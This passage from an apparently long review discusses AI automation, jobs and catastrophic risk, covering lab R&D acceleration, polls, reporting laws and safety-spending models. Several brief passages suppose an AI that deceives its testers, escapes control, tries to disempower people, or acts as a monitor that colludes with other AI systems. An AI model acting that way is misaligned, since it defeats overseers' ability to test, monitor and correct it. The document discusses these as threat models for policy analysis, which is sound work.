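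National employment data would barely register any of this. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 AI researchers in the US, or about 0.006% of American jobs. The Current Population Survey covers roughly one household in 2,200, so it would include four or five of them. Even if all 10,000 lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would not visibly change. And there would be no such losses if, as Cotra assumes, the companies' human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. Acemoglu's method would also give this saving almost no weight, because AI researchers' pay is a tiny share of GDP. Other occupations would be affected only later, once companies had released better models and employers had started to use them.

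Faster AI research raises risk mainly by leaving less time to test each model and to write laws for it. It could also lower risk if AI sped up safety research as much as capabilities research. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. On 10 November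 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Do worries about jobs help or hinder regulation?

Public worry about job losses could help build support for regulating AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Pew report from April 2025, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

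*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, offers only indirect evidence that worries about jobs affect support for AI regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, but did not differ between occupations. The paper suggests that people in all kinds of work share the concern about jobs, but people's own job prospects may instead have little to do with their views on regulation. "High risk" could also mean anything from redundancy to extinction, so the result doesn't show which fear is linked to support for regulation.

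Support for regulation also reduces catastrophic risk only if the regulation addresses that risk. A law requiring hospitals to keep their receptionists, for example, would not stop an AI company from training a dangerous model. If politicians felt that passing such a law had dealt with AI, fears about jobs might even delay work on other dangers.

Researchers have mostly studied the reverse of this kind of distraction, whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a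 catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people's ratings of how serious the effects of those harms would be fell by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but the larger experiment that followed did not reproduce this. Job losses were among the harms that worried people most, whatever they had read.

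This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. The experiments didn't directly test whether job fears crowd out concern about catastrophe, but one group read about immediate harms, so the same data could help answer that. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how officials divide their limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Research on the pandemic suggests that attention to a problem can fall even when worry about it doesn't. Sisco and co-authors (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but that people did not worry less about climate change.

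Anyone who claims that the jobs debate distracts from catastrophic risk should have to show that legislators spent time on it that they would otherwise have spent on, say, biological weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies the same standard to critics who argue that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment, which draw attention from present harms. It replies that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment need not mean less attention to harm.

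### Using unrest to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred go further and propose using anger about automation to win an international ban on research into advanced AI. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents for the same purpose. But accidents are unpredictable, and companies can present them as faults they have fixed. Sterri and Skjelbred think mass job losses would be harder to dismiss and would bring in unions, small businesses and other groups that have so far taken little interest in AI safety. Workers' movements might also be better than a small group of experts at coordinating across borders.

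The strategy works only if automation is fast. If jobs disappear gradually, displaced workers may blame themselves for having the wrong skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income.

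An ethical objection is that this would harm people now, when neither the ban nor the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is certain. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the strategy is "ethically dubious" but consider it less dubious than allowing accidents. They argue that society generally permits automation because it benefits almost everyone in the long run, and that a firm may replace its workers if it follows basic procedures such as giving them notice.

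That defence doesn't cover what Sterri and Skjelbred propose. A firm that buys software to cut costs gains nothing from its former workers' misery, and would do just as well if the state supported them. The strategy depends on their suffering, and would mean opposing support that makes automation easier to justify. It also relies on concealment. Some members of the movement would speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed, and Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan could defeat itself if it became public. Campaigning alongside workers who have already lost their jobs would avoid most of these objections.

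The practical case has weaknesses too. People who lose their jobs want work or money, and a ban on research gives them neither. They might settle for compensation or limits on how employers use AI. Sterri and Skjelbred regard such a settlement as a weak and temporary victory because dangerous research could continue. Unrest can also fail completely. When the Luddites smashed textile machines in the 1810s, the British government sent in soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanisation went ahead.

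Sterri and Skjelbred also consider the objection that the backlash would come too late, because companies can build dangerous AI long before employers have reorganised around it. They reply that investors will want revenue, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support that order. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, while economists still struggle to find any effect of AI on total employment.

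### Catastrophes that don't need unemployment

Many people who work on catastrophic risk think the labour market is mostly irrelevant to it. A small group could use AI to design and release a new virus, or hackers could use it to attack a power grid or a hospital system, without any job losses beforehand. An AI with its own goals could deceive its testers and escape their control inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that such dangers don't require AI to automate much human work and could be worth prioritising in their own right.

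On this view, job losses are a poor warning sign of catastrophic risk because they can lag behind the danger by years. A model can have a dangerous ability on the day its training ends, whereas employers take years to reorganise. Even if unemployment and danger rose together, that would not show that one caused the other, because more capable AI could cause both. Paying every displaced worker a full salary would help those workers, but it would not make it harder to design a dangerous virus.

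Qureshi nevertheless sees widespread automation as making all these dangers more likely and harder to manage. An AI that tried to disempower people would have more means to do so if it already ran important parts of the economy. Automated science could produce new weapons faster than defences against them. Several crises could also arrive at about the same time, when governments were already struggling to keep up.

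These arguments are plausible, but they concern automation more than unemployment. If AI replaced the engineers in a power grid's control room, it would have the same control over the grid whether or not they found other jobs. Qureshi also thinks that people who concentrate on unemployment overlook something more important. Unemployment would leave a government with less money, less public trust and less time to deal with an outbreak or a cyberattack. That would make a catastrophe somewhat harder to handle, but nobody has measured by how much.

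These dangers therefore depend more on which jobs AI takes over than on how many. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, employ people to check whether a customer is trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. Replacing a few dozen of these employees with software that an attacker could fool might raise the risk of a pandemic more than replacing a million call-centre workers.

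## Should AI governance give economic research priority?

Some economic research deserves priority in AI governance. The best case is for using economics to make AI safer, but most of the public debate concerns counting jobs. At least three kinds of work share the name:

| Kind of research | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Tracking today's labour market | Do firms that buy AI hire fewer beginners? |
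| Studying economies transformed by AI | What happens to wages if machines can do almost everything? |
| Applying economics to safety | What would give AI companies a reason to test their models properly? |

An argument for one kind of economic research can be a poor argument for another. A payroll study won't help a regulator design safety rules, and a model of full automation won't help a city decide how to retrain its office clerks. Whether the research deserves priority also depends on who is deciding, because a labour ministry with a research budget has different alternatives from a charity that wants to prevent human extinction.

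### Scale and likelihood

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers focus too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk. They think the greatest immediate risk may be that AI takes away people's economic dignity and their control over their working lives. They describe six dangers, including automation that outpaces society's ability to adapt, students who stop learning because AI does their work, and companies that exploit artists' copyrighted material.

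Hazra and colleagues' main evidence of lost work is a study by Demirci and co-authors, which found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT's release. The data come from online freelancing, where clients can switch to AI more easily than employers with permanent staff can. The study is better evidence that the harm is immediate than that it is the greatest. Much of what Hazra and colleagues recommend is policy, such as royalties for people whose work trains AI, which governments could adopt without funding more economic research.

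A more numerical argument is based on expected deaths. A 50% chance of an economic collapse that kills 50 million people and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion both come to 25 million expected deaths, so on this view they deserve equal attention. The 50 million figure relies on research by Harvey Brenner, who linked each one-percentage-point rise in US unemployment to about 2% more deaths.

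Later studies found the opposite. Ruhm (2000) found that US death rates fell by about 0.5% when unemployment rose by one percentage point, and Finkelstein and co-authors found a similar fall during the Great Recession, partly because the air was cleaner. Losing a job can still raise that person's risk of death. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50–100% in the year after they lost their jobs. But if deaths in the whole population don't rise with unemployment, the estimate of 50 million has little support.

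The comparison also depends on ethics. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* points out that someone who counts future people's welfare as much as their own will probably prioritize preventing extinction. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has more reason to work on jobs. If job losses also make catastrophe more likely, people with either view should care about them, though nobody has measured how much they raise the risk.

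### Is the field crowded?

The guide suggests ranking problems by how many people they affect, how badly, how easily researchers can make progress, and how many others are already working on them. Labour economics does worst on the last criterion. The guide notes that much of the economics of AI is already about displaced workers, and central banks, universities, statistical agencies and AI companies now publish on the subject.

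Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, rejects the view that the subject is too crowded and describes the mismatch between supply and demand for research as "unlike anything I have seen". Chandar co-wrote the best-known payroll study, so the opinion is well informed, but it comes from someone with a professional interest in the field. The shortage of evidence from other countries is a more persuasive argument. In October 2025, Chandar knew of evidence on employment from only two countries outside the US, Britain and Denmark. Chandar's later study of multinational companies covers 41 countries, but it can't replace detailed national studies, especially in countries where many people work in call centres.

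Both sides can therefore be right. Another paper on young American programmers may add little, while a first good study of call-centre workers in the Philippines could add a lot. The guide also describes AI's effects on poorer countries' economies as particularly neglected.

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic give a reason to fund measurement before large effects appear. The pandemic raised unemployment so suddenly that the cause was clear without sophisticated statistics, but AI's effects may be gradual and easy to confuse with other changes. Massenkoff and McCrory expect methods set up in advance to be more reliable than analysis after the fact, because researchers can't go back to run a survey they missed. Choosing a method before seeing the results also prevents researchers from picking whichever comparison gives a striking answer.

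The main objection comes from the economist Jed Kolko, who reviewed the evidence for Brookings in March 2026. He argues that even a solid finding about AI's present effects is a weak signal about the future, because firms take years to reorganise and the technology keeps changing. This is a good objection to funding one-off estimates to predict the 2030s, but a weaker one to building data systems. An estimate of how the chatbots of 2024 affected pay becomes dated quickly, whereas a government wage record that lists each worker's occupation would be just as useful in 2030.

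### Do governments already have the tools?

Governments have dealt with unemployment for a long time. They can pay benefits, fund retraining, cut interest rates and spend more. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". A clerk who is laid off needs an income whether software or a recession caused it, so governments can help without first working out how many jobs AI has destroyed.

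Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* replies that unemployment insurance is meant to replace income temporarily and steady the economy in downturns, not to support people through a permanent change in the kinds of work available. Six months of benefits can support an accountant until firms start hiring again, but won't be enough if employers no longer want accountants.

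The existing tools also work less well than the argument assumes. The Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) points out that during the pandemic, many US states' benefit systems took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. States could repair those systems without new research on AI.

Choosing what else to offer is harder. The framework describes mixed evidence on traditional government retraining and better results from short programmes tied to particular employers. It also considers wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. In an American study, the scheme raised employment enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Trials comparing these policies could therefore be more useful to a government than another estimate of AI's share of past job losses.

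### How much is safety worth?

Money for labour research could instead pay for technical safety work, such as checking whether models deceive their testers, or for security against people who might steal or misuse the models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses economics to estimate how much such work is worth.

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

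That is the value of removing the risk completely, which spending may not achieve. In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction, and the best division is the one where an extra dollar does equal good in either use. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 is about 180. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with a δ of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, at which 1% more spending reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. Even so,

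0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much society has already spent. Jones's main assumptions are that the danger comes in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

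| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs, but zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% while keeping the other main assumptions makes the best amount zero.

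Apart from the last row of the table, these results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn that democratic governments can't base policy on arguments about the distant future, because those arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

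The weakest part of Jones's calculation is its assumption about how effectively spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Under the main assumptions, the US would spend about $4.6 trillion a year, more than safety researchers could put to good use at short notice. The model also treats society as a single decision-maker, whereas a country that pays for safety shares the benefit with countries that don't. The calculation gives little support to any particular level of spending, but it is a convincing argument against spending almost nothing, unless one thinks the risk is tiny or that money can't reduce it.

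Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that if nobody can stop AI development, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid extinction, even at the very low estimates of the risk given by sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They contrast this with an estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI concern safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal". Publication counts are a crude measure of spending, but the gap is large enough that better figures would probably not reverse the conclusion.

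### Economics applied to safety

These calculations don't show that all the money should go to computer scientists. AI safety includes a problem that economists have studied for decades, in which one party relies on another whose goals differ and whose actions are hard to observe. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know what options a worker has, the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, which may be false for a powerful AI. The open problems in the guide for economists include finding the best arrangement without that assumption and stopping an AI that monitors other AI systems from colluding with them.

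Economics can also show when a company will take risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose that delaying a model for more tests costs the company $100 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. The delay is worth $500 million to society. But if the company has $5 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, so the delay saves it $50 million. It will release the model early even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. Compulsory insurance, or a rule that companies must pass the tests before release, could solve this problem, but a higher limit on damages would not.

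This work is probably more neglected than labour economics. The guide suggests that economists may find it hard to publish studies of extreme outcomes such as extinction, because the profession prefers to study trade-offs. Those studies could still help the people who write safety rules.

### What a finding is worth

A simple formula helps to compare research projects:

value = chance that the finding changes a decision × gain if it does − cost

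Suppose a government plans to retrain office clerks, and a $20 million study has a 5% chance of leading it to switch to a different scheme that would do $2 billion more good. The study's expected net value is 0.05 × $2 billion − $20 million, or $80 million. A second study of the same question, at the same cost, might have only a 0.5% chance of changing the plan, which would give it an expected net loss of $10 million. If the government has already signed contracts it can't cancel, even the first study would lose the full $20 million. Research is therefore worth less when the field is crowded or the results arrive late, because it is less likely to change a decision.

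The same method can compare the study with a safety project. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A safety project that also cost $20 million would be as valuable as the first study if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 34 million. Many people who work on catastrophic risk would expect a good project to do better than that. But no experiment could detect such a small change, so the comparison depends on judgement.

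Tiny probabilities can also justify funding almost any research. Someone could claim that a payroll study has a one-in-34-million chance of preventing extinction, and nobody could prove them wrong. Funders trying to prevent catastrophes can therefore reasonably ask applicants to name the decision their research could change, who would make it, and how it would reduce the danger. Research on liability for AI companies can meet that test fairly easily. Most studies of entry-level hiring can't, but they can meet the equivalent test for a labour ministry, which decides how to spend billions on training and benefits.

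### Policies that unemployment would trigger

Anthropic's framework gives the US government three sets of responses, to use at different levels of unemployment:

| Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow displacement |
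| Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, possibly paid for by new taxes on capital or AI use |

This company proposal has no legal force. Anthropic does not yet endorse particular taxes or payments for the highest level. At the middle level, it supports rules on the pace of displacement only if they apply to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

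The unemployment rate is a practical trigger because the government publishes it every month and most people understand it. But it hardly changes when graduates take worse jobs than they hoped for. It also rises in every recession, and it reached 10% in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The framework recommends also watching labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income.

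It also says that a temporary shock and a lasting fall in the demand for labour need different responses. Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting decline, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. Research that distinguished the two early could therefore change a major decision. The investment accounts, however, need time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,629 after ten years but only $1,103 after two, so waiting for conclusive evidence would defeat their purpose.

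The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a US bill that Senator Ron Wyden released on 23 October 2026, has a similar trigger. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26. The draft text (U.S. Senate, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, 2026) would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks at all times, which some now don't. The bill is draft legislation (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026), and Blake gives it long odds without Republican support because Democrats lack a Senate majority.

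Officials could extend everyone's benefits in a downturn without knowing what AI has done. But another part of the bill would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, so an official would have to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of technology. Researchers struggle to answer that question even for whole occupations. Offering retraining to everyone who loses a job would cost more but avoid the problem.

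### Laws that make employers report

Several US laws and bills would require employers to report when AI causes layoffs. The table draws on Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

| Law or bill | Main reporting requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, revised layoff notices | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025 |
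| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California, SB 951 | Notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, at companies and federal agencies | Before Congress in December 2026 |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Proposed, with a Senate hearing in July 2026 |

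New York's experience is discouraging because no employer cited AI in the year after the state changed its form. Yet Giella reports that US companies publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The figures cover different places and kinds of layoff, but incentives probably explain some of the difference. Kolko notes that chief executives can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Employers gain no such credit from ticking a box on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

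Even honest answers would miss much of what economists want to know. The American evidence points mainly to young people whom employers never hired, and layoff notices don't record hiring that never happened. The Clarity Act might help, since one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives says it would cover changes in hiring. It would also make the data public every quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require Quarterly Reports on the Job Effects of AI*. California's law orders a state department to study AI's effects on hiring.

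Researchers would probably learn more from the PREPARE Act than they can from layoff notices. The Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how workers move between affected jobs, and encourage companies to share data on their AI use. At the July hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili proposed going further by linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay, and by adding occupations to the wage records that employers already submit. American researchers could then make comparisons more like the Danish ones. The government would have to protect people's privacy, and employers would have to fill in one more field, but the records would be useful for studying any change in the labour market, whether or not AI caused it.

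### Who pays for the research, and who has the data?

AI companies pay for a growing part of this research. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* reports that Anthropic started a programme in June 2025 to support work on AI's economic effects. A year later, it committed an initial $200 million to research on jobs and the economy, according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (2026). WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reports that the money will support research trials and evaluations of promising policies, but that the company gave few details. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

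Companies also employ economists directly. Anthropic's team developed the observed exposure measure. It also built the model, described in *What will our economic future look like?*, that produced the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030. Economists at Google wrote the study that found that job postings were falling before ChatGPT's release, and researchers at OpenAI helped create the most widely used exposure scores.

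An AI company could benefit from exaggerating AI's effects, which makes its product look powerful, or from playing them down, which makes regulation look unnecessary. Anthropic has published both kinds of message. In June 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, argued that significant and lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The next month, Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant impact on the US labour market so far. Both could be right, since Amodei was talking about the future. It is mildly reassuring that McCrory was willing to publish a finding that gives little support to his employer's warnings, but that finding is also convenient for a company that faces regulation.

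Company forecasts can reach lawmakers without attribution. When Senator Josh Hawley presented the Clarity Act, he said experts project unemployment of 10–20% within five years. Amodei gave the same range in 2025, and it is far above what most economists and forecasters in later surveys expected.

Medicine has better evidence on how funding affects research. A 2017 review by Lundh and co-authors found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results. A similar comparison of studies on AI and jobs would be useful but harder to interpret, because it is less obvious which results favour the sponsoring company.

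TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most. Thirteen found that AI was displacing many workers or would do so, 13 found the effects unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for the losses. More than half of the 13 that found displacement had used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, and some had used the same model they were assessing. This is a real weakness, but mainly one of accuracy, since independent academics use AI raters too. TechEquity is an advocacy group with its own view of the technology industry. Its sample also reflects what journalists choose to cite more than what economists find, because newspapers prefer dramatic findings.

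Control of the data is a more serious problem than funding. Only AI companies know in detail how people use their products, and they decide what outsiders can see. Chandar wants them to share the number of users and conversations and the amount of text their models process, and to survey users about their occupations instead of guessing from what they type. Other companies control important data too. Chandar's own payroll research depends on a partnership with ADP, and Chandar signed a letter asking the US Department of Labor for good public data. Anthropic's framework accepts that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story" and calls for reporting requirements on AI developers, including Anthropic. A legal duty would be better than voluntary sharing, because a company could not stop reporting when the results became embarrassing.

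AI companies could also help settle how AI affects hiring. Chandar suggests that one of them offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and follow what happens for months or years. Researchers could then estimate the effect of adoption as Raymond and Dillon did with contract reviews, except that the offers would be random. To keep the company's interests from influencing the result, independent researchers would need to publish their method in advance, hold the data themselves and have the right to report whatever they found.

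### What the field should study next

Kolko's review recommends that researchers study how AI affects labour supply and hiring, as well as employers' demand for workers. AI could change how many people want to work and for how long, for example by freeing parents from chores or making it more entertaining to stay at home. It could also help people find suitable jobs, or make hiring harder by flooding employers with applications. Kolko points out that the contraceptive pill transformed women's careers, although few economists would name it among the technologies that most changed the labour market. The pill would have had an exposure score of zero, because these scores are based on which job tasks a technology can do.

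Researchers have also neglected how people move from one job to the next. Office and clerical jobs are spread much more evenly across the country than the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports, so Kolko thinks displaced clerks may find other work nearby. Researchers could test this now by following clerks who lose their jobs for any reason. Chandar asks whether a receptionist and a software developer should both retrain as nurses, or whether the best choice depends on what each can already do. Answers would help governments choose training programmes even if AI's effects turned out to be small.

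Kolko also asks researchers to share their data and measures, make their results usable by policymakers, and state which historical comparisons they rely on. The last request matters because the comparison often determines the conclusion. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed about as quickly as it did after 1984, when computers were spreading through offices, and after 1996, when businesses were adopting the internet. That is reassuring if AI spreads in a similar way, but much less so if AI eventually does most kinds of work.

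The review warns of two biases. Researchers tend to study whatever they have data on. The people who write about AI and jobs also now have jobs exposed to AI, which was less true when the worry was about factory robots. More data would help with the first bias. At a March 2026 event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), researchers asked for data that link firms to their employment, records of each worker's occupation and employer, and figures on AI adoption outside the US.

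All of this would improve the tracking of ordinary jobs, but it would not cover the few jobs that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as those of AI researchers and soldiers. For those, a government could ask AI companies each year how much of their research is still directed by people, and ask its own army and police which decisions still need a person's consent. This would cost very little compared with a national survey.
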